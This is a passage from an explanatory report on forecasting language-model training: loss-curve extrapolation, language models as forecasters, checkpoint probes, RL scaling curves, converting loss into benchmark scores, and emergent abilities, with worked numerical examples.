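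Part of this agreement comes from the rescaling. A run that happens to be unlucky at 80% is usually still a little unlucky at the end, and dividing by its own final loss cancels much of the bad luck. But there is also a mathematical reason to expect the curves to coincide. Suppose that, at a constant learning rate and in suitable units, the loss above L₀ is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν) for a model with p parameters after t tokens. To get the lowest loss for a given compute, the developer has to keep the two terms in a fixed ratio r = ν/μ at the end of every run. The rescaled curve is then

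ℓ(x) = (r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

and p has disappeared. If r is 1 and μ is 0.5, a model of any size that is a quarter of the way through its run has 1.5 times its final excess loss.

Both the argument and the experimental results depend on scaling the runs consistently. In the chess models, the best training length grew as the 1.02 power of model size. With a power of 1.2 instead, the final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves no longer coincided. The curves also failed to coincide when networks of every width used the same learning rate.

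Qiu's rescaling needs the final loss, so it can only describe finished runs. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, turned it into a forecast and tested the pattern on larger language models, with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that the curves coincide when three things match across sizes:

- the learning-rate schedule, as a function of the fraction of training completed;
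- the number of training tokens per parameter;
- the optimizer's timescale, which is roughly the fraction of the run over which it averages its updates.

The timescale is τ = B/(ηwD), where B is the number of tokens in a batch, η the peak learning rate, w the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters) and D the total number of training tokens. Bergsma and colleagues divided each curve by its final loss without subtracting L₀, so they didn't have to estimate that constant, which caused so much trouble in fits to finished models.

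To forecast a large run, the developer first trains a small model with the same three settings and divides its loss curve by its final loss. The developer then trains the large model partway and looks for the final loss that best lines up its partial curve with the small model's. Suppose the small model's loss at 30% of training was 1.10 times its final loss, and the large model's loss at 30% is 2.42. The forecast is 2.42/1.10 = 2.20. If the right ratio for the large model was really 1.11, the true final loss is 2.18, so a mismatch of 1% in shape costs about 0.02. (In practice the method matches a whole stretch of the curve.)

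Bergsma and colleagues tested whether such forecasts could pick the best weight decay from partial runs. They could stop at 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and at 10% for one with 3.3 billion, and still choose a setting with close to the best final loss. Picking the run with the lowest loss at that point failed for the smaller model. This is strong evidence that the method ranks runs correctly, but weaker evidence about the error in a single forecast, because an error that shifts every forecast equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

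The method also requires a family of models whose curves coincide. The released Llama-2 models were trained with different numbers of tokens per parameter and different timescales, and their curves do not coincide. A small Llama-2 model's curve would therefore have the wrong shape for predicting a large one's.

### Language models as forecasters

Curve-fitting methods use only numbers, whereas an experienced researcher also reads the settings and the code. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether language models can do the same. It collected 682 public training runs and gave each forecaster the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and extracts from the code. The forecaster then had to predict eight later points on the curve.

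Forecasts were scored by skill, where 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means perfect.

| Kind of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning loss | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Mixed runs by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A skill of 0.70 means that the error was typically 30% of the error from repeating the last value. If a run's later losses averaged 0.20 below the last observed one, the forecast's error would be 0.06. This is much worse than the errors of the learning-rate formulas, but the forecasters had a harder task because they had no other runs of the same model and saw only a fifth of the curve. The language models' lead on pretraining loss is also small. The later part of a smooth curve can mostly be predicted from its early part, and the two strongest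 models reached most of their skill after seeing a tenth of the run.

The main advantage of language models is that they can take planned changes to a run into account. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the visible part of the curve. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read descriptions of the runs and correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs that differed in this change. Choosing the run that was ahead at the end of the visible part was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116.

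Giving the models complete curves from similar past runs also helped, and cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39% when the collection of past runs was large. Letting the models run code and search the literature helped little. A developer with thousands of private runs therefore has a considerable advantage over an outsider, though its forecasting model may be no better. Zhao and colleagues trained an open model with 9 billion parameters on public runs that matched the best commercial model on loss curves.

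No forecaster was good at predicting failures. When a run was about to fail, with only 2% of its budget left before the failure, the best models ranked it as riskier than a healthy run about three times in four. Further ahead they did worse. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, no general method caught half of the failures. (Stronger language models have come out since, and they may do better.)

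### Probing a checkpoint

Testing a checkpoint directly gives evidence about the second link, from loss to capability, but it is slow because the model has to write out answers to thousands of questions. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, replaced most of this work with a probe, a small second network. The probe reads the internal activity of the checkpoint as the checkpoint processes a question, and estimates the probability that its answer would be correct. To train the probe, they had the checkpoint answer each practice question several times and recorded how often it was correct.

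On checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the probe cut evaluation time from about 47 minutes to 3. Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a question the model can answer above one it can't. The probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks in mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge, compared with 0.58 for estimates based on the model's loss and 0.5 for guessing. This comparison concerns which questions a single checkpoint can answer, so it does not show that loss is a poor guide to how the average score changes from one checkpoint to the next.

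A probe trained on an early checkpoint kept most of its accuracy on later ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 on the final pretraining checkpoint. Someone has to run the probe on each later checkpoint after it exists, so this isn't a forecast. The method also needs the model's weights, so a regulator who receives only a log of losses can't use it.

The probe can also greatly underestimate serious damage to a model. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the parameters, the model's average score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's estimate fell only from 52% to 46%.

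### Reinforcement-learning runs

In reinforcement learning the curve to extend is a success rate, which can't rise above 100% and often levels off well below that. Khatri, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to such runs, in a study that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the formula as

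r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where r₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Forecasters most want to know the ceiling, but it is hard to estimate early. In an invented example, two runs start at a success rate of 30% and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 70% and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches the halfway point at 15,000 GPU-hours.

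| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Success rate, ceiling 70% | Success rate, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| 2,000 | 36.7% | 37.1% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| 50,000 | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| 100,000 | 66.4% | 82.2% |

Because success rates are noisy, the two runs are almost impossible to tell apart for the first 2,000 hours. The data provide little information about where the curve will level off until it starts to bend.

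In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it to the end, and the later results followed it closely. This extrapolation only doubled the compute, whereas Marin's forecast of pretraining loss extrapolated by a factor of 300. Khatri and colleagues measured the success rates on problems like the ones in training, but scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, also rose steadily as training continued, which suggests that the gain extended beyond the training problems.

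An RL run that looks worse than another after a few thousand hours may still finish ahead. According to the survey, allowing longer answers or using larger batches slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Model size had the largest effect. A much larger model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

Zhao and colleagues provide a useful check because their RL runs came from more than twenty different projects rather than one carefully stabilised recipe. Given the first 20% of a run, the best curve-fitting method in their main comparison was only slightly better than repeating the last value. Claude Opus 5 did better than the curve-fitting method, and about a third of its lead came from reading the descriptions and code. The two studies are compatible, since RL progress seems to be predictable when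 the recipe is stable and the curve has already begun to bend, but much less predictable from the early part of an arbitrary run. Other recent work, such as *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), concerns how best to scale the compute used to generate attempts in RL.

Even an accurate RL curve would cover only the tasks that the developer chose to measure. Estimating how much general capability RL adds requires comparisons across released models.

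### What breaks an extrapolation

Changing the length of the run is the simplest way to make a forecast wrong. Suppose the developer of the 40,000-step model decides at step 32,000 to keep the learning rate at its peak and train for 80,000 steps in total, again lowering the rate over the last fifth. The same formula then gives a final loss of 2.650 instead of 2.701. The two runs have the same loss curve up to step 32,000, so no one could tell them apart from that part of the curve.

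A developer can also resume a run that seemed to be over by raising the learning rate and training on more text. In Tissue's formula, raising the rate makes S₂ fall, so the loss jumps before it starts to improve. A higher rate produces a bigger jump and then a faster improvement. Someone who saw only the jump might think the run had gone wrong.

Changes in the training text are harder to account for. Tissue and colleagues state their law for a fixed training set and a fixed held-out set, and leave changes in the mixture for later work. Many developers change the mixture just as they lower the learning rate, so both changes affect the loss at once, and it may end above or below the forecast. Bergsma and colleagues deliberately kept such late additions out of their models, so their results don't show how accurate the method is when developers make them.

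The loss sometimes spikes during a run, and the developer has to decide whether to wait for it to recover or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Bergsma and colleagues write that this decision currently requires human judgment. None of the formulas above has a term for spikes, so a forecaster has to assume that the loss will return to its earlier curve.

Restarts can cause much less visible faults. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the smoothed training loss rose noticeably only after 90% of training. By comparing the curve with a smaller model's, they found that the problem had begun at around 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers and the new setup triggered a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss. After they fixed the error and resumed from a point before it, the run followed the expected curve. An outsider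 who extrapolated the curve at 80% would have used faulty data.

Even in a healthy run, forecasts based on training loss can be wrong. Bergsma and colleagues saw evidence of this in the larger models among those they trained on the most text per parameter. Late in the run, these models' training loss began to fall faster than expected, but their held-out loss stayed on the projected path.

### What an outsider would need

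The methods differ a good deal in what someone outside the company would have to obtain.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with learning rate | Loss so far, past and planned learning rates, a related run in which the rate fell | Final loss |
| Matching to a smaller model | Loss so far, planned tokens, a small model's full curve with matching settings | Final loss |
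| Language model | Loss so far, settings, description of the plan, ideally similar past runs | The rest of the curve |
| Probe | The checkpoint's weights, questions with known answers | Current success on those questions |
| S-shaped RL curve | Success rates until the curve bends, RL compute so far and planned | Later success rates |

Apart from the probe, none of these methods requires access to the model. A developer could supply everything the other methods need in a small file, but may not want to share the settings and reference curves because they are commercially valuable. The log should include frequent measurements, the held-out loss, and any restarts or changes to the text. Zhao and colleagues' forecasters lost most of their skill on the runs by members of the public, and the researchers traced much of that drop to sparse and noisy logs.

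The planned values are harder to check than the past ones. An outsider can ask for the remaining schedule, the number of tokens left and the planned RL, but the developer may change these plans in good faith. The forecast is then only as reliable as the latest plan, so the outsider would need to hear about changes before they take effect.

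## Experiments that turn loss into benchmark scores

A developer who has forecast a model's final loss still has to predict what the finished model will be able to do. To make that prediction, researchers train a family of small models, record each one's loss and benchmark scores, and use the pattern to predict the scores of a larger model that they kept out of the fit. These experiments test the second link, from final loss to general capability. Most start from the planned size of the run, so they also test the first link, the forecast of the final loss.

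### Two ways to forecast a score

The two-stage method predicts a loss and then converts it into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predict the loss with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D. They convert it with an S-shaped curve,

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

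where Acc is the accuracy, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets how steep it is, and a and b fix its top and bottom. A model with a high loss guesses, so its accuracy stays near chance, and a model with a very low loss gets almost everything right.

The direct method fits a curve from training compute C to the score and leaves the loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose

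−ln Q = A / C^α

where A and α are fitted and Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. On questions with four options, a score of 70% becomes Q = (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, and −ln Q is 0.51. If ten times the compute reduces that to 0.36, Q rises to 0.70 and the score to about 77%. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval pass rates was also a direct forecast.

The two-stage method often uses a task loss, which is the model's average loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. Bhagia and colleagues measure it in bits per byte of the answer, so that it depends less on how the developer splits text into tokens. A developer can calculate the task loss for any checkpoint, but an outsider can't calculate it from the loss on a held-out set alone.

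Converting a loss into a score can magnify a small error. On HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted gives an accuracy of 62.5% at a task loss of 0.77 and 67.1% at 0.75, so an error of 0.02 in the loss there changes the predicted accuracy by almost 5 points. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the curve is flatter, and the same error always changes the prediction by less than 2 points.

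### Averages and single benchmarks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of text. They used the loss on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, to predict the average error rate over 17 benchmarks:

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

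Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ are fitted constants. The formula implies that, at least over the tested range, each equal drop in loss removes more errors than the one before.

Gadre and colleagues predicted the benchmark results of their largest model, trained on 138 billion tokens, from a fit to models that together used a twentieth of its compute. The predicted average was within 0.05% of the true value for one collection of text, 0.14% for another and 2.94% for the third. But predictions for individual benchmarks were off by 2% to 82% of the true error rate. The worst were for HellaSwag, which were off by 26%, 80% and 82%.

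The 0.05% miss must be partly luck. For a model with a benchmark error rate of 40%, it would be only 0.02 percentage points, which is less than the noise in most benchmarks. The same method missed by 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. When Gadre and colleagues removed the largest model from the fit, the 0.05% miss grew to 10.64%. They made good loss forecasts with about a tenth as much compute.

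Average scores are easier to predict than individual ones because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. If the forecasts for 17 benchmarks each had an independent error of 10 points, the average would typically be off by 10/√17, or about 2.4 points. A capability index such as the ECI benefits in the same way, but a forecast for a single ability, including a hazardous one, does not.

Meta used a two-stage forecast while developing Llama 3, a family of open models released in 2024. It first predicted the loss on the correct answers of ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same method on their own models and got poor predictions. They point out that Meta could fit its curve to a huge number of checkpoints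 from Llama 2, the previous generation. A developer without that many checkpoints can't expect the same results. Even an accurate forecast for one benchmark is only weak evidence about general capability.

### A ladder for individual benchmarks

To forecast scores on individual benchmarks with little compute, Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, and saved checkpoints along the way. They fitted the formula for the loss to the finished models, and the curve from loss to accuracy to about 1,400 checkpoints. They then predicted the scores of two open models, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, which had trained on about 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens. These used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest of the 16 models. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models combined.

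The table gives the errors in percentage points, first with the task loss and then with the ordinary loss on C4.

| Benchmark | Questions | Task loss: 7B | Task loss: 13B | C4 loss: 7B | C4 loss: 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
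| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

With the task loss, the average error was about 4 points for both targets, which is good for such a long extrapolation. But on the two ARC benchmarks, the formula predicted too high a loss for the large models, so they scored 8 to 11 points better than forecast.

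The C4 loss had a slightly lower average error than the task loss, mostly because it avoided the failure on ARC. This is encouraging for outsiders, since the losses that companies publish are for held-out text rather than benchmark answers. However, the C4 loss did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag. These two benchmarks have by far the most questions, and Bhagia and colleagues consider them the most reliable guide to how hard the forecasting is. On a benchmark with only 500 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 2 points, so a forecast that is off by only 1 point may just be lucky.

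A developer can get some warning of which forecasts will fail. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Benchmarks with more fluctuation tended to have larger forecast errors at 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.82.

Predicting the task loss from compute alone raised the error in the predicted MMLU loss from 1.3% to 4.3% for the 7B model and from 0.2% to 5.2% for the 13B model.

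In all the results above, the researchers took the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the more familiar format, the model sees the options and picks a letter. Small models only guess at this, so Bhagia and colleagues could not use the ladder to fit the curve. They fitted it instead to early checkpoints of the target model, using roughly the first half of the 7B run and the first quarter of the 13B run, without the very earliest part. Together with the ladder's forecast of the task loss, this curve predicted the final MMLU scores to within 0.3 and 0.4 points. The result covers one benchmark and two models, but it suggests that developers can use checkpoints to forecast some scores that they could not forecast before training.

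### Two studies that disagree

Chen and colleagues concluded that the two-stage method clearly beats the direct method, but eight months later Krajewski and colleagues concluded the reverse. The errors in the table are percentages of the true score.

| | Chen and colleagues (April 2025) | Krajewski and colleagues (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the fit | 12 models, 43 million to 3 billion parameters | A large grid of runs, 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
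| Largest target | 13 billion parameters | 17 billion parameters |
| Compute of targets, relative to largest fitted run | 5 and 10 times | Up to 6.7 times |
| Benchmarks | 6 | 12 |
| Loss used in the two-stage method | Loss on held-out text from five domains | Loss on correct answers |
| Direct formula | Acc = (C/C₀)^α | −ln Q = A/C^α |
| Two-stage error | Within 5% (7B) and 10% (13B) | 6.4% to 6.7% on average |
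| Direct error | Larger on all six benchmarks | 2.0% on average |

Chen's direct formula is a plain power law, which would pass 100% with enough compute and cannot produce an S-shaped curve, while Krajewski's starts near chance, climbs and levels off. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also tried a formula close to Krajewski's. It still did worse than their two-stage method, and its predictions were very unstable on HumanEval and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

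Chen and colleagues attributed the direct fit's poor predictions to a lack of usable data points. A direct fit needs finished models that score above chance. On most of their benchmarks, that took more than 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and only three of their 12 models had used that much. The two-stage method could also use checkpoints, and they saved up to 30 of these per run. Krajewski and colleagues had many more finished models, from 130 experiments with 48 different compute budgets.

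The studies also tested different two-stage methods. Krajewski's version predicts the loss on correct answers, as Meta's did, and this approach also failed for Chen and colleagues. Their successful version used the loss on general text and converted it into a score with a straight line. So no one has compared the strongest methods from the two studies on the same data.

Bhagia and colleagues' results fit this account. When they merged their two stages into a single formula, they had to estimate seven numbers from 16 finished models, and the average error rose above 30 points. Krajewski's formula has only two numbers to estimate. The direct method seems to do well when the formula is simple and the developer has dozens of runs that score above chance, while the two-stage method makes better use of a few runs.

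The advantage of Krajewski's direct formula over the two-stage method may be much smaller than the table shows. In the paper's separate results for the 12 benchmarks, the formula's errors average 4.7%, not 2.0%. They range from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a programming test.

The two-stage method can use the loss that an unfinished run has actually reached, an advantage that neither study measured. A direct forecast depends only on compute, so it stays the same even if the run goes badly or the developer finds a better recipe.

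### Wrong answers affect the score

A model gets a multiple-choice question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one. Its score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too, so even a perfect forecast of the loss on correct answers is not enough to determine it. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that this dependence on the wrong options is a major reason benchmark scores have been so hard to predict.

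Suppose a question has options of equal length, and consider the correct one and the strongest wrong one.

| Model | Probability of correct option | Probability of best wrong option | Loss on correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 2% | 3% | 3.91 | Wrong |
| Finished model A | 4% | 5% | 3.22 | Wrong |
| Finished model B | 4% | 3% | 3.22 | Right |

Both finished models have improved by the same amount on the correct option, but only model B gets the question right, because model A has also become more confident in the wrong option. This can easily happen because a model learning what plausible answers look like will also raise the probability of plausible wrong answers.

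An obvious remedy is to predict a loss that compares the correct option with the others, such as the negative logarithm of the correct option's share of the options' total probability. Counting only the two options in the example, this loss is −ln(4/9) = 0.81 for model A and −ln(4/7) = 0.56 for model B, so it distinguishes the two models.

Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss of this kind. When they used its true value for the large models, it predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.75%, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary task loss. But they could not forecast its value well enough. On PIQA, which has two options per question, guessing corresponds to a loss of 0.69, and 0.65 already corresponds to 83% accuracy, so small errors in the forecast loss cause large errors in predicted accuracy. On MMLU, the error of the complete forecast rose from about 1% to about 20%.

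The ordinary task loss doesn't measure a model's confidence in wrong options, yet it predicted MMLU scores to within a point. This is probably because, across thousands of questions and among models trained on the same text, confidence in wrong options changes predictably with confidence in correct ones. Schaeffer's argument therefore applies more to comparisons between models from different families, where there is less reason to expect this pattern.

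### Why the training data matters

Among models trained on the same data, loss predicts capabilities surprisingly well. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models with the same loss had the same capabilities even if they differed in size, architecture, tokenizer or training settings. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives an example with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some repeated their training text and others trained on paraphrases, but on every benchmark all the runs fell on a single curve of score against loss.

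Loss does not always predict downstream performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hong Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on downstream tasks.

The relation is much less stable when the training data changes. Suppose the losses on two kinds of text, L₁ and L₂, each follow the usual scaling law, L = aC^b + c, with different constants. Solving one equation for C and substituting it into the other gives

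L₂ = c₂ + a₂ × ((L₁ − c₁)/a₁)^(b₂/b₁)

This is a loss-to-loss law, which lets a forecaster convert a loss on one text into a loss on another without knowing the compute. In 2024, David Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that losses on different datasets do predict one another in this way. Benchmark answers are also text, so the same reasoning covers the step from pretraining loss to task loss. But all six constants depend on the training data. If a developer adds more code to the mixture, the loss on code falls faster relative to the loss on everything else, and the old conversion no longer holds.

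An average loss can hide such a change completely. On a held-out set that is half code and half prose, one model might have a loss of 0.80 on the code and 2.40 on the prose, while another has 1.00 and 2.20. Both average 1.60, but the first model is probably better at programming because its loss on code is lower.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used results from Gadre and colleagues to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes a lot of code. When loss was measured on C4 text, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When loss was measured on code, the C4 models scored much higher than RedPajama models with the same or lower loss. The C4 models had high loss on code because they had seen little of it, but HellaSwag doesn't test code. On CoQA, which tests answering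 questions in a conversation, changing the held-out text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

OpenAI measured its published losses on its own code, so they could mislead in the same way if the share of code in its training data changed from one model to the next.

Measuring loss separately in several domains can improve forecasts. Chen and colleagues trained small models on mixtures with between 0% and 50% code, measured their losses in five domains, and used a very small neural network to convert the five losses into a benchmark score. The network predicted the scores of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to within 10% on most benchmarks; the exception was TriviaQA, with errors of 20% to 30%. Predictions from a single average loss were considerably worse. But when every model had trained on the same mixture, the five losses rose and fell together,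 and using all of them made the forecasts worse.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that converting loss to benchmark scores accurately required more than 200 held-out sets. The Capability Salience Vector averages the losses on individual tokens, weighting each token by how much it matters for a particular ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also argues that averaging over tokens discards useful information. It trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families absent from its training data.

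A regulator who receives only one loss per model cannot apply any of these corrections. With almost no extra work, a developer could report separate losses for a few dozen kinds of text, which would make the figures much more informative.

### How often scores follow a regular curve

Lourie and colleagues also asked how many benchmarks improve regularly as loss falls. They re-examined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested and found a close fit to the expected trend for 18 of them, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

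- scores that fell as the loss improved;
- scores that changed direction;
- scores that were too noisy to predict;
- scores with no visible trend;
- scores that stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

Two papers used the same models, but one paper's title says that models "scale reliably" and the other's says that scaling is unreliable. The papers differed in how they selected and grouped tasks. Gadre and colleagues averaged over 17 tasks, and included a task only if a model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 points. Lourie and colleagues looked at every task separately.

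The figure of 39% also depends on the test, which counts a task as regular only if its score is a straight-line function of a simple transformation of the loss. Tasks whose scores follow an S-shaped curve therefore count as irregular, although a forecaster with enough data may be able to fit the curve. All the models were also too small to do many of the harder tasks. The result is evidence that a forecaster has to check each benchmark before extrapolating it, but it doesn't show that 61% of what a frontier model does is unpredictable.

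Details of the test also matter. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of DataDecide, another project that trained small models on some of the same datasets. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one project and rose smoothly in the other; the projects used different numbers of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide's scores seemed to have no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

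The S-shaped curve is itself a source of trouble. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the fit depends on the starting guesses and settings of the fitting procedure. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted both stages to the smallest models in a ladder and predicted scores of practically zero for the larger ones, which was wrong by 16 to 24 points. A curve fitted only to models that fail contains no information about where scores begin to rise. Stronger models from elsewhere can supply it, as Llama 2 did for Meta, but a developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to use. (The next section deals with such sudden rises.)

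*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) trained models of different sizes on SMILES strings, which represent molecules as lines of text. The pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters and more data, as it does for ordinary text. But in some settings, the models' ranking by loss did not predict their ranking on downstream tasks. Performance on a specialised scientific task therefore may not follow the loss, even when the loss follows a smooth scaling law.

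### The distance to frontier models

Apart from Meta's, these forecasts were for models far smaller than those at the frontier. The largest was OLMo 2 32B, trained with 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Bhagia and colleagues predicted its benchmark scores with the same small ladder. The errors were larger than for the 7B and 13B models, though the benchmarks that had been easier to predict mostly remained so. Most of the benchmarks consist of short questions with known answers. None of these experiments predicted whether a model could complete a software or research project that takes a person several days.

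The target models were also unfinished by commercial standards. Bhagia and colleagues tested OLMo 2 before the late stage of its pretraining. Gadre and colleagues say they left out post-training. So do Krajewski and colleagues, who expect it to require different formulas.

Pretraining loss can at best forecast a model's success rate at the start of RL. Two models with the same starting rate can finish with very different rates, depending on the tasks and the amount of RL their developers choose, and none of these experiments measured the effect of those choices.

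## Abilities that appear abruptly

A model's loss can fall smoothly throughout training while a particular ability appears suddenly, which is a problem for the second link, from loss to capability. Gadre and colleagues and OpenAI largely avoided this problem because they forecast scores on tasks that small models could already do to some extent. A forecaster worried about a hazardous ability often has no such scores, since every model so far may have failed completely.

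### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, but one with 13 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10²² FLOP, did much better. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until training compute reached 10²³ FLOP, so compute alone did not determine when the ability appeared.

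A score that stays flat as models grow is also poor evidence that a larger model will lack the ability. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat guessing without a major change in design.

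Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They concluded that scores can hide progress, but they still could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from harsh scoring. Over 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench used one of two metrics. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

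If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of a completely correct answer is roughly pⁿ. This assumes errors are independent, which is a simplification. The table applies the formula to a task with 20 steps.

| Success rate per step | Loss per step | Expected failed steps | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1.2% |
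| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

When a task requires many correct steps, the number of failed steps falls steadily as training compute grows, but the success rate on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a test of 100 problems with 20 steps each, a model that succeeds at 80% of steps would solve about 1% of problems on average, but would score exactly zero about a third of the time.

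Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they still counted wrong answers but used many more problems, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. They had only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual rise in that gap would look like a jump.

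This is convincing for arithmetic, but it helps a forecaster only if they have picked the right smooth measure in advance. In the example, they would need to know that the task has 20 steps and that all of them must succeed, and they would need a way to score each one. Someone who assumed 10 steps would predict a success rate of 60% at 0.95 per step, and someone who assumed 30 would predict 21%. The digits of a sum are easy to score separately, but breaking into a computer system has no agreed list of steps, and a model might find a route that skips some the forecaster expected. Once the ability has appeared, a researcher can search through many measures for one that rose smoothly all along, but by then the forecast is no longer needed.

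Even when forecasters choose the right measure, they have to predict it precisely. If they predict a success rate of 0.95 per step and the true rate is 0.97, the model completes 54% of 20-step tasks instead of the predicted 36%.

### How an average hides a jump

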